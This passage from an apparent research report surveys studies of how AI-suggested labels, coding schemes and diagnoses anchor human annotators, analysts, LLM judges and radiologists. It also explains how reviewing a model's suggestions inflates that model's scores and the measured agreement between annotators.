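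| Workers who had to choose the label | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the different formats. Full agreement was most common, at 38 percent, when the labels were already highlighted. At the usual threshold of three workers, the formats differed by at most six percentage points, so telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

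The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote when they worked alone and 66 to 79 seconds when they saw GPT-4's labels. In a smaller test on conversations from Boston, with a different category scheme, the times were 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment does not show that suggestions themselves slow people down.

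Workers who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. But they did no better on the test questions mixed in with the quotes, which workers overall failed 11.6 percent of the time. These easy questions were chosen because nearly everyone had agreed on them in an earlier trial, so they would mainly catch people who were not paying attention. A project manager who asked the workers how the labelling had gone would have heard better reports from the groups whose answers had moved towards GPT-4's.

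The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Workers without suggestions applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of the three personal motives. Workers who saw suggested tags applied it to 19, which tied it with "Getting back to normal". A health department planning a vaccination campaign might draw different conclusions about how much statistics matter to residents, depending on which set of labels it used.

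It is unclear which count is closer to the truth, because Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key and workers in their earlier trial had agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree. People choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled more than 10,000 short texts for attributes of the speaker. It reports that a language model caught labels the annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that a dish did not look vegetarian. Some of the extra labels in the vaccine experiment may have been corrections of the same kind.

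### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often score a labelling model with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the ground truth. Recall is the share of the ground-truth labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to a count of matches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (model's labels + ground-truth labels)

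Suppose an AI applies the label "mistrust" to 50 of 100 texts. People working alone apply it to 30 texts, and 20 of these are among the AI's 50. The AI's precision is 20/50, or .40, its recall is 20/30, or .67, and its F1 is 40/80, or .50.

Now suppose people see the AI's labels before they decide. They apply the label to 40 texts, 35 of which are among the AI's 50. Precision rises to .70 and recall to .88, so F1 is 70/90, or .78, even though the AI's 50 labels are the same in both cases.

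The same thing happened in the vaccine experiment. GPT-4's average F1 was .47 when measured against labels from people working alone, and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in the same way, and its score rose from .44 to .79. The increase was largest for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4 went from .20 to .76. The score did not increase for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 already scored .81 against labels from people working alone.

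A higher score would be justified if the suggestions had led people to better labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this possibility with parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Researchers commonly built the ground truth for parsers by having people correct a parser's output.

The annotators were five students with two months of training and several months of experience. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, without knowing where it came from. This produced three versions of the ground truth. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the connection and the grammatical label right.

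| Ground truth | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human annotations | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored almost the same when people produced the ground truth. When it came from one parser's output, that parser won by three to four points. A comparison between models can therefore depend on which model labelled the data first, even when experienced annotators then review every label.

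The fifth student compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the version that began with a human annotation in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. That share rose to 74 to 85 percent when a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed, and fell to 52 to 58 percent when both parsers had proposed the same label.

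These results suggest that reviewers let through many mistakes that only one parser made, which lowered the quality of the labels and raised that parser's score. The labels that both parsers shared were about as good as the human ones, so part of the higher scores may have been deserved. Nobody made this comparison in the vaccine experiment, so it is unknown how much of the gain there was deserved. Either way, a fair test of a model needs labels from people who have not seen its output.

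### Why agreement stops being evidence of quality

Annotation projects usually report how often their annotators agree. If people working separately choose the same label, they were probably responding to something in the text, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. This inference fails when they have all seen the same suggestion, because the suggestion could have led them to the same mistake.

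Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree in 58 percent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), and the majority answer of five annotators is right in 84 percent. Now suppose they all see suggestions from an AI that is also right 70 percent of the time, with errors independent of theirs. For each case, each annotator has a 50 percent chance of accepting the suggestion without reading the case, and otherwise ignores the suggestion.

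Each annotator is still right 70 percent of the time. But any two now agree in 68.5 percent of cases, because they sometimes copy the same answer. The majority answer of five is right in only 75 percent of cases, because adding annotators helps less when they tend to be wrong on the same ones. The data would look better by the agreement statistic, even though the final labels had become worse.

*JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for annotation, describes the same problem in software that combines labels from several annotators. If the software treats their labels as independent, it becomes overconfident when they agree and may accept a wrong label. Beck and colleagues, whose emissions experiment appeared earlier, similarly warn that many studies of pre-annotation measured quality by agreement, which may overestimate the quality of labels from people who saw the same suggestions.

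In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), one group of annotators first labelled social media comments about the housing market by themselves, recording, for example, how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The same annotators then reviewed a language model's labels for another set of comments. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in the same way between the two sets, so it is unlikely that differences between the comments caused the change.

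The lost disagreement may have been useful for a task like this. Two people can read the same complaint about landlords and reasonably differ on how worried the writer is. If both accept "very concerned" because a model proposed it, the dataset no longer records that the complaint was ambiguous.

A second opinion from another language model is not independent of the first. In the vaccine experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (average F1 of .62) more than either agreed with people working alone. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found the same pattern in replies to YouTube videos. The models agreed with people on an easy fifth of the replies, but on the rest they agreed more with each other than with the human labels. A researcher who treats agreement between two models as confirmation could be mistaking a shared tendency for independent evidence.

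### Which wrong labels reviewers catch

Unlike the vaccine experiment, the emissions experiment had an answer key for counting mistakes, because experts had already extracted the figures from the company reports. Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 online workers and wrote all the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they could decide exactly where the errors would be.

Each participant checked suggestions for ten tables. For the first three tables, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The other seven were the same for everyone, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers also varied how much work a correction took and whether participants could earn a bonus.

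Half of the participants could reject a suggestion with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. As the researchers predicted, the second group rejected fewer suggestions and so left more wrong ones in place. But they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent, although the researchers found no effect on accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants.

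The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* mentions only the increase in undercorrection, which makes the requirement sound more harmful than it was. The researchers interpret the result as effort avoidance. Another possibility is that some people looked for the correct value and found that the AI had been right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true.

Participants whose first three suggestions were wrong treated later suggestions no differently from participants whose first three were right. This counts against the idea that first impressions of an AI determine how people review its work. But the test was short, and participants who overlooked the early errors would have had no reason to trust the AI less.

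The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in base pay, if they finished among the most accurate 10 percent. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with more negative views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The link with accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people could still explain the link.

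The advantage of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours people who reject many suggestions. Suppose a sceptic catches 60 percent of wrong suggestions but rejects 20 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 50 percent and rejects 10 percent. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 69 percent of the time and the enthusiast 67 percent. If 10 of 100 are wrong, the sceptic is right 78 percent of the time and the enthusiast 86 percent.

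The same calculation applies to requiring annotators to enter a correct value, which is extra work. If most suggestions are right, reducing overcorrection matters more, and the requirement could raise accuracy noticeably. Even then, it could be a bad choice if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

The kind of error made a larger difference than anything the researchers varied between groups.

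| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could catch a misspelt figure just by comparing it with the table. To catch a breach of the rules, they had to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of each screen. Their accuracy on these breaches was 31 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Most people accepted the incorrect figure because it was in the table and looked plausible.

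Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct suggestion. The AI gave the right figure for a table from BlackBerry's report, but recognising this required knowing two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of participants accepted the figure. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not have helped here and might have led more of them to reject it.

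The time people spend reviewing a suggestion gives little indication of whether it is wrong. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 on screens with correct ones. Those who spent longer overall tended to miss fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results show which errors get through human review, but not how many people would have made the same mistakes reading the tables alone. Some of the 69 percent who accepted figures that broke the rules would probably have picked those figures themselves.

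### Studies in which annotators stayed critical

Other researchers have concluded that suggestions improve labels without making people uncritical. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to label whether Twitter posts supported measures against the pandemic, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. (Jacob Beck, who led the emissions experiment, is a different researcher.)

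The researchers trained a small language model on 200 posts that four experts had labelled. Of the 21 students who labelled posts, seven worked without the model's suggestions, seven saw its suggestions throughout, and seven saw suggestions from a version that later learned from each student's own labels. To compare the groups, the researchers mixed in 60 posts that the experts had labelled.

| Group in the German study | Accuracy on the experts' posts | Agreement between students (Fleiss' kappa) |
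|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | .48 |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 91% | .78 |
| Suggestions from a model that kept learning | 83% | .65 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The suggestions clearly helped on these posts, where the students' answers could be checked against expert labels. But the model had learned from those same labels, so its suggestions were right on 94 to 97 percent of the posts. In an earlier test on posts kept out of its training, it was right on 68 percent. The students' gains therefore show the benefit of nearly perfect suggestions. The researchers had no answer key for the new posts, where the model was weaker, so they could not measure accuracy there.

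Students appear to have stayed critical, since they accepted suggestions about as often in the second round as in the first. They accepted 73 percent of the fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, and 68 and then 69 percent of the other model's. If they had come to trust the model too much, the rate should have risen. They also corrected some obvious errors, such as when the model labelled a post about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government measures, apparently because it contained the word "measures".

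The suggestions could have biased students by a constant amount from the start even though the acceptance rate was stable, and the label counts hint at this. Students most often corrected the model's suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated", so the model suggested "comment" too often. Students without suggestions labelled 35 percent of posts as comments and 40 percent as unrelated. Those who saw the fixed model's suggestions labelled 42 percent as comments and 33 percent as unrelated. The posts were random samples, and the difference is in the direction expected from anchoring, but with seven students in each group it could also reflect individual habits.

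The researchers also removed one student who had accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each post. Removing the student makes sense for building a good dataset, but it leaves the clearest case of overreliance out of an estimate of how people respond to suggestions. A large project that does not track time might never notice such a person.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) studied video labelling, where suggestions can save much more manual work. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (a crime, accident or catastrophe). Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with segments proposed by a model. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, three with suggestions and three without.

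Suggestions cut the average time from 190 seconds to 146, or 23 percent. The result probably differs from the vaccine experiment's because the tasks differ. Ticking a box takes a moment with or without an AI suggestion, while finding where an event starts and ends takes much longer than adjusting a proposed segment.

The volunteers also agreed more with each other when they had suggestions (.67) than when they didn't (.62), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether the suggestions had misled people, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with a consensus of all six people who had labelled the video. The match was nearly the same with suggestions (.64) as without (.63), which the researchers took as evidence that people had corrected the model's mistakes.

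This test would miss much of the anchoring, because half of the people behind the consensus had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had led all three of them to the same wrong boundary, the consensus would have shifted towards it too. A consensus of only the three unaided people would have been a better standard. Segments made with suggestions also scored as more coherent on another measure, but that score came from the same family of models that had proposed the segments.

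Gutiérrez and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that the suggestions "do not distort user judgment". They claim less in the abstract of the 2026 version, presented at a machine learning conference, where they call the experiment a pilot and report no large overall shift away from the consensus. They suggest that the model mainly helped people standardise where segments begin and end. That influence would be harmless if the exact boundary were arbitrary, but not if annotators disagreed about when an argument in the street became a crime.

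Both studies are compatible with the vaccine experiment. The suggestions shown to the German students were nearly always right on the posts with known answers, and the video volunteers had on-screen evidence that could reveal a bad segment. In the vaccine experiment, a label such as "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" left more room for interpretation, so a worker could accept GPT-4's label without overlooking anything obvious.

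### When the reviewer is another AI

Some projects now use a language model to review labels or score answers, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". People often calibrate these judges on human-approved labels. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that if the people who approved the labels were correcting an AI's proposals, their anchoring carries over to the judge and the errors compound. A judge may also respond directly to earlier labels in its instructions.

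*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models and 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and code reviews. The models rated each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they received only the text and the rating criteria. In another, they were also given an earlier score and told that the text was a revision and which attempt it was. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

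Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this information. With GPT-4.1, the average rating fell by 0.41 points and the share of texts that passed fell by 14 percentage points. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

The judges did not always behave like people who adjust from a starting number. On one story, GPT-4.1 lowered its rating by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of an earlier failing score seemed to matter more than how low it was. On a summary, its ratings did rise and fall with the earlier score. The models could not detect that the scores were random, and a real earlier evaluation would be evidence worth using. But a project may wrongly count the new rating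 as an independent check.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A weaker model had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and 222 of its labels were wrong when compared with the correct answers, which people had supplied. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it did not see the weaker model's label, but only 11.3 percent when it did.

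For the 219 cases that the weaker model had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without an earlier label, or about 10 percent. These switches are the machine equivalent of negative consultations. The prompt also included other details about the earlier attempt, so the label may not have caused the whole effect.

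Telling the judge to ignore earlier evaluations removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance cases, though GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 4 percent of the cases it had otherwise judged correctly. The same warning did not reduce the overall drop when the judge rated a summary, and asking the judge to reason through each criterion before rating made the drop larger.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found more variation. With its standard prompt, AI judges hardly moved towards false labels, but with a prompt that asked for reasoning, the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed them almost completely. Whether an earlier label influences an AI reviewer seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt, so a project would have to test its own combination.

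Earlier labels can also affect decisions about new cases. Some systems look up similar past cases and show them to a language model along with their outcomes. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) flipped a quarter of the stored outcomes at random and measured a shift of about 16 percentage points in the new decisions. The researchers then had a second model decide each past case again from its facts, without seeing the stored outcome, and showed the first model its answer instead. This reduced the shift by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, less than the target of at least 70 percent, partly because the second model made mistakes of its own. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out no reduction at all.

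## What happens when AI proposes the categories themselves

In the annotation experiments above, people chose from a list of categories fixed in advance. Researchers who study interviews or open survey answers often have to create their own. In thematic analysis, a common method for this, they read the material, attach short labels called codes to passages, and group the codes into broader themes. Language models can now draft the codes, so a researcher may see the material and a ready-made set of categories at the same time.

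### What a category scheme decides

As in the hotel case, reviewers can correct every label and still have no way to record something the scheme leaves out. Such a gap is also hard to notice, because reviewers compare each label with the text beside it, and a missing category gives them no label to compare. Suppose an AI's scheme has a category for "AI and ethics" but none for policing. If a reviewer files every complaint about facial recognition cameras under ethics, readers of the final report cannot tell how many people were talking about the police.

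An "other" category helps only with passages that fit nowhere else, and a broad category such as "AI and ethics" leaves few of those. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe *TACT*, a procedure for analysing text with several AI models. They note that a code the models miss at the start is harder to recover than a coding error, which the other coders can expose.

Different models draw different distinctions from the same material. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight language models the same 15 interviews on each of six workplace topics and asked each model for a coding scheme. GPT-4.1 produced 15 codes per topic on average and DeepSeek v4-pro produced 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, for protected time and recovery, and for stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had none of these but did have a code for fragmented work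 and task switching. An employer who wanted to know how many people mentioned long hours could count them directly with Claude's scheme but not with GPT-4.1's.

The models also differed in which codes they gave ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. For interviews on employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave levels to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. The scheme a team accepts therefore also determines what the team can measure by degree.

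Consistency checks do not reveal these choices, because a scheme with no code for working hours can score as high as one that includes it. When one model applied its own scheme three times, the runs agreed well, with averages from .76 to .92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Tamme and colleagues had no human schemes for comparison. Each model also made only one scheme per topic, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

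### Four experts build a topic list

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues studied both building a scheme and then applying it. The participants were four experts in international policy, and the material was eight hour-long interviews with influential people in Indian AI policy.

In the first step, two experts worked unaided and two had help from GPT-4. Each pair covered the same four interviews, two per person. The aided experts received definitions of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn from the interviews. They also received transcripts in which it had already marked those topics. Each expert wrote a list of topics, each pair merged its lists, and then all four agreed on a final list.

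The pair working without AI suggestions ended with 27 topics, while the pair given GPT-4's suggestions ended with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. While thinking aloud, they at first questioned whether its labels were too general, but grew more comfortable with them over time.

The gap between the pairs is smaller in the individual lists. The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, and the aided ones 14 and 12. The unaided pair had 8 topics in common and kept everything, ending up with 27. The aided pair had 6 in common and cut their combined 20 topics to 12. About half of the gap therefore arose when the pairs merged their lists, and they may simply have had different ideas about how long a list should be. The longer list is not necessarily better either, since the four experts together settled on 20 topics.

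Of those 20 topics, 8 matched GPT-4's exactly and 7 combined or split topics on its list. The other five had no counterpart: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of them came up rarely, but civil society advocacy had 16.4 percent coverage in the experts' annotations of the first four interviews. In the final discussion, the experts "adamantly" defended policing and surveillance, although its coverage was only about 6 percent. They could defend these topics because two people in the discussion had built their lists without GPT-4's.

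The comparison probably overstates GPT-4's performance, because the final list is not an independent standard. Two of the four experts had worked from GPT-4's list, and the final list copied some of that list's definitions word for word, including those for "digital governance" and "marginalized populations". Even the unaided pair had seen two of the topics on GPT-4's list, because the researchers showed them to all four experts as examples.

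In another respect, the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues conclude that language models find broad topics and miss subtle ones, but they prompted GPT-4 to make its labels "as generalizable as possible". GPT-4 might have produced a different list if they had asked for specific topics.

### Do newer models and human analysts miss categories too?

Choudhuri and colleagues found fewer gaps with 2026 models. They gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 256 online discussions about a coding assistant, and each model proposed codes independently. Before looking at the output, two of the researchers coded 50 of the discussions themselves. They found no code that the models had missed.

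Another team had coded the same discussions by hand in 2023, and the scheme built from the models' proposals had counterparts for 46 of that team's 48 categories. Nine of the scheme's 72 codes had no counterpart in the human one, including the wish for the assistant to work behind a company's proxy server. The two researchers were testing a procedure they had designed, and the models may have seen the published categories in training. Still, the results suggest that AI-made schemes don't always have the gaps found in GPT-4's list.

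Human analysts also miss categories. *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025) compared an AI's coding scheme with two made by people, and found that the AI's scheme differed from the human schemes about as much as those differed from each other. Every scheme had codes that the others lacked. The AI favoured general themes, while the people sometimes added codes for an individual's experience, such as "Biographical Context". A missing category is more likely to go unnoticed if all the analysts start from the same list.

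### The same experts apply the list

In the second step of Choi and colleagues' study, the four experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of four new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggested labels already in place. The assignments rotated so that each interview was labelled once with suggestions and once without.

The table shows how fast each expert worked and how closely each agreed with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, here in percent).

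| Expert | Agreement alone | Agreement with suggestions | Words per minute alone | Words per minute with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 37% | 71% | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 60% | 62% | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29% | 84% | left out | left out |
| Average | 44% | 72% | 96 | 225 |

Agreement rose for every expert and on every interview, and GPT-4's measured accuracy rose with it for the reason given in the previous section. Choi and colleagues attribute the change to anchoring and report a p-value of about 1 in 100 trillion. They calculated this by treating each of roughly 176 paragraphs per condition as separate evidence, although only four people made the decisions. If suggestions had no effect and each person's agreement was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for all four one time in 16.

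Results from four experts can show that a large shift is possible in people who know the subject, but not how large it usually is, since the increase ranged from 3 to 55 percentage points. They also cannot show whether the labels became worse, because there was no independent answer key for the interviews and moving towards the model can also mean accepting a topic the expert had overlooked.

The speed figures cover only three experts because interruptions made Expert 4's timing unreliable. Choi and colleagues link faster work to greater agreement with GPT-4, but Expert 3 doesn't fit that explanation, having worked almost four times as fast with suggestions while agreeing with GPT-4 hardly more than without them. Perhaps confirming a label the expert would have chosen anyway takes less time than choosing it from 20.

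In surveys before and after the study, all four experts preferred to work with AI recommendations. Their stated trust in the recommendations did not rise. Two were neutral both times, one trusted them slightly, and one trusted them to some extent.

### Warning analysts about anchoring

A natural response is to tell people about the problem. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested this with six analysts and 23 school improvement plans, in which principals in Missouri set out their goals and how they would measure progress. ("P-20" means education from preschool to graduate school.)

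All six analysts first read the same 11 plans and listed topics. Two worked without AI, and two received a list of eight topics from a language model. The last two received the same list with a warning that explained anchoring, noted that researchers had found it in people who saw AI suggestions, and asked them to be "extra critical". The six then agreed on a final list of 13 topics and applied it to the other 12 plans. In this stage, every analyst worked under all three conditions.

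| Condition | Topics in the pair's list | Of these, on the AI's list | Later agreement with the AI's labels | Later agreement between analysts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 4 | 54.6% | .57 |
| AI suggestions | 8 | 3 | 73.4% | .71 |
| AI suggestions and warning | 11 | 7 | 71.4% | .69 |

The warning hardly changed how often analysts agreed with the AI's labels. The warned pair's topic list overlapped more with the AI's list than the unwarned pair's did, though with only two people in each condition, this may reflect the people rather than the warning. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions just as often when told on screen to verify. Akter and colleagues' warning said analysts could delete or modify what the AI had marked, but it included no method for finding what the AI had left out. Five of the final 13 topics, including attendance and classroom environment, were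 absent from the AI's list.

The study's design may have hidden some of the warning's benefit. In the second stage, analysts always worked alone first, then with suggestions, then with suggestions and the warning. Two had read the warning in the first stage, and all six had discussed their lists with each other, so the "unwarned" condition included people who knew about anchoring. The fixed order also makes the speeds hard to interpret. Analysts labelled 90 words a minute in the warned condition, compared with 71 with unwarned suggestions and 74 alone, but they had also had the most practice by the time they reached the warned condition.

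Akter and colleagues also report no significant difference between conditions in how often analysts found each of the 13 topics, and they concluded that people had not relied on the AI too much. This seems to contradict the first result, but both can be true. If a suggestion leads an analyst to add "curriculum" to one passage and drop it from another, agreement with the AI changes while the total stays the same. The test was also weak. For the topic of academic assessments, which analysts working alone found in about 20 percent of passages, the margin of error on the effect of suggestions was about 13 percentage points either way. And because everyone used the same 13 topics by this stage, the test could not show whether suggestions had kept a category off the list.

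Suggestions also did not clearly save time while analysts were drawing up their lists. Analysts working alone spent about 384 seconds on a plan, and those given suggestions without a warning spent two seconds less. Akter and colleagues suggest that analysts spent the time they saved on checking the AI's work.

### Researchers who treat AI codes as provisional

Many qualitative researchers say they would never adopt a machine's codes unchanged. In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (Nyaaba, Min and colleagues, 2026), three experienced researchers used a customised ChatGPT to code interviews about teacher education in Ghana, then revised its output with tracked changes. One described the rule as "upholding human codes over AI codes". This researcher replaced the category "Professional (dis)engagement" with "Professional challenges" because the lecturer in the interview was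 working under strain but had not withdrawn.

The logged revisions are milder than the researchers' descriptions of them. Of 38 recorded actions, 18 refined the wording of a code or its explanation, 12 were comments, five inserted a new code or quotation, and only three deleted something or changed a category. One researcher replaced a phrase about extra time and effort with "emotional labor and professional strain", which changed the idea's connotation but not its place in the analysis.

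The researchers may have deleted few of the AI's codes because the codes were good, or because they had begun to interpret the interviews in terms of those codes. Nyaaba and colleagues did not have anyone code the same interviews without the tool, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished. The three researchers also knew that their revisions were being studied, which may have made them revise more than they otherwise would have.

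Other teams revise the AI's first draft more heavily. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), a researcher reread the transcripts line by line, removed codes that departed from the speakers' meaning, merged duplicates and added codes that the model had omitted. Rereading the transcripts can reveal ideas missing from the draft. A second researcher then checked the finished codes against the transcripts, which is dependent verification, the same arrangement that left so many errors uncorrected at Statistics Sweden.

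Researchers' preferences may also lead them to work with AI in the order that carries more risk of anchoring. For *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 qualitative researchers, most of whom preferred to code without AI. As a second choice, they were open to an AI that suggests codes for a person to accept or reject. Many disliked coding first and having an AI review the result, because it weakened their sense that the analysis was their own. Yet of the two ways of working with AI, only coding first lets researchers form a view of the material before the AI's codes can influence it. These are stated preferences, and Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype they showed, which displayed AI-generated themes, may have anchored what people said.

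### Whether analysts' schemes grow alike

If several analysts start from one AI's codes, their schemes may converge. Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in an experiment with CoAIcoder, a tool that gives people coding together suggestions from a shared model. Choudhuri and colleagues summarise the finding as the coders' codes becoming more alike. According to Puranik and colleagues, the tool made the work more efficient and raised agreement, but risked "shallow agreement", in which people converge on the AI's suggestions without interpreting the text for themselves.

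The topic lists in Choi and colleagues' study do not show this effect. The unaided experts shared 8 of the 27 topics they named, and the aided experts shared 6 of 20, about 30 percent in both cases. But the two experts in each pair had read different interviews, which would have made their lists differ with or without suggestions. In the school-plan study, analysts agreed more with each other when they had suggestions, but by then they were applying the same list.

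Stronger evidence comes from creative work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. People who brainstormed with a language model also produced a narrower range of ideas than people without one. Building a scheme resembles brainstorming because the analyst has to think of categories that are not yet on the list. But the interviews constrain which categories fit, so some convergence between analysts could mean that they have all found what is in the interviews.

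The range of schemes in Tamme and colleagues' study suggests that analysts who use different models would converge less than analysts who share one. But even different models overlap, as GPT-4 and Llama did in the vaccine experiment. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Early fixation

Research on design fixation may explain why people given a list mostly edit it. Seeing an example makes its features so easy to recall that they crowd out other possibilities. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes this effect in online design contests. When contestants can see the leading entries, their designs are better on average but much less original than when they can't. If category schemes follow the same pattern, an AI's draft would protect an inexperienced analyst from a poor scheme but make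 an unusual one less likely.

Experiments on AI and fixation have produced mixed results. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, reviews a study in which people had to protect an egg dropped from 10 metres. Those who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas but remained fixated on particular solutions. The paper also describes an image-generating system that led designers to explore more creatively, so the form of the help may matter.

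The effect may also depend on when people see the AI's suggestions. *Timing Matters* (2025) argues that consulting a language model too early can set people on a fixed path when they should still be generating alternatives, and recommends that they produce some ideas of their own first. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), research on homogenization has rarely varied the stage at which the person contributes. In both topic-list studies, the aided experts received the AI's list before drafting their own, so neither study can show whether the same list would have narrowed their thinking less if they had seen it later.

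## How suggested diagnoses change doctors' judgements

Doctors who read medical images often work much like the annotators described earlier. They look at a case, see an AI's suggestion and choose from a short list of categories. But doctors have years of training, and a wrong choice can send a healthy patient for a biopsy or leave a cancer untreated. Experiments on doctors therefore test how much expertise limits the influence of a suggestion.

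### Radiologists and a supposed AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean the breast looks normal or any finding is benign, 3 is borderline, and 4 and 5 mean the radiologist suspects cancer and will usually consider a biopsy.

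The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct. Of the next 40, which counted towards the results, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

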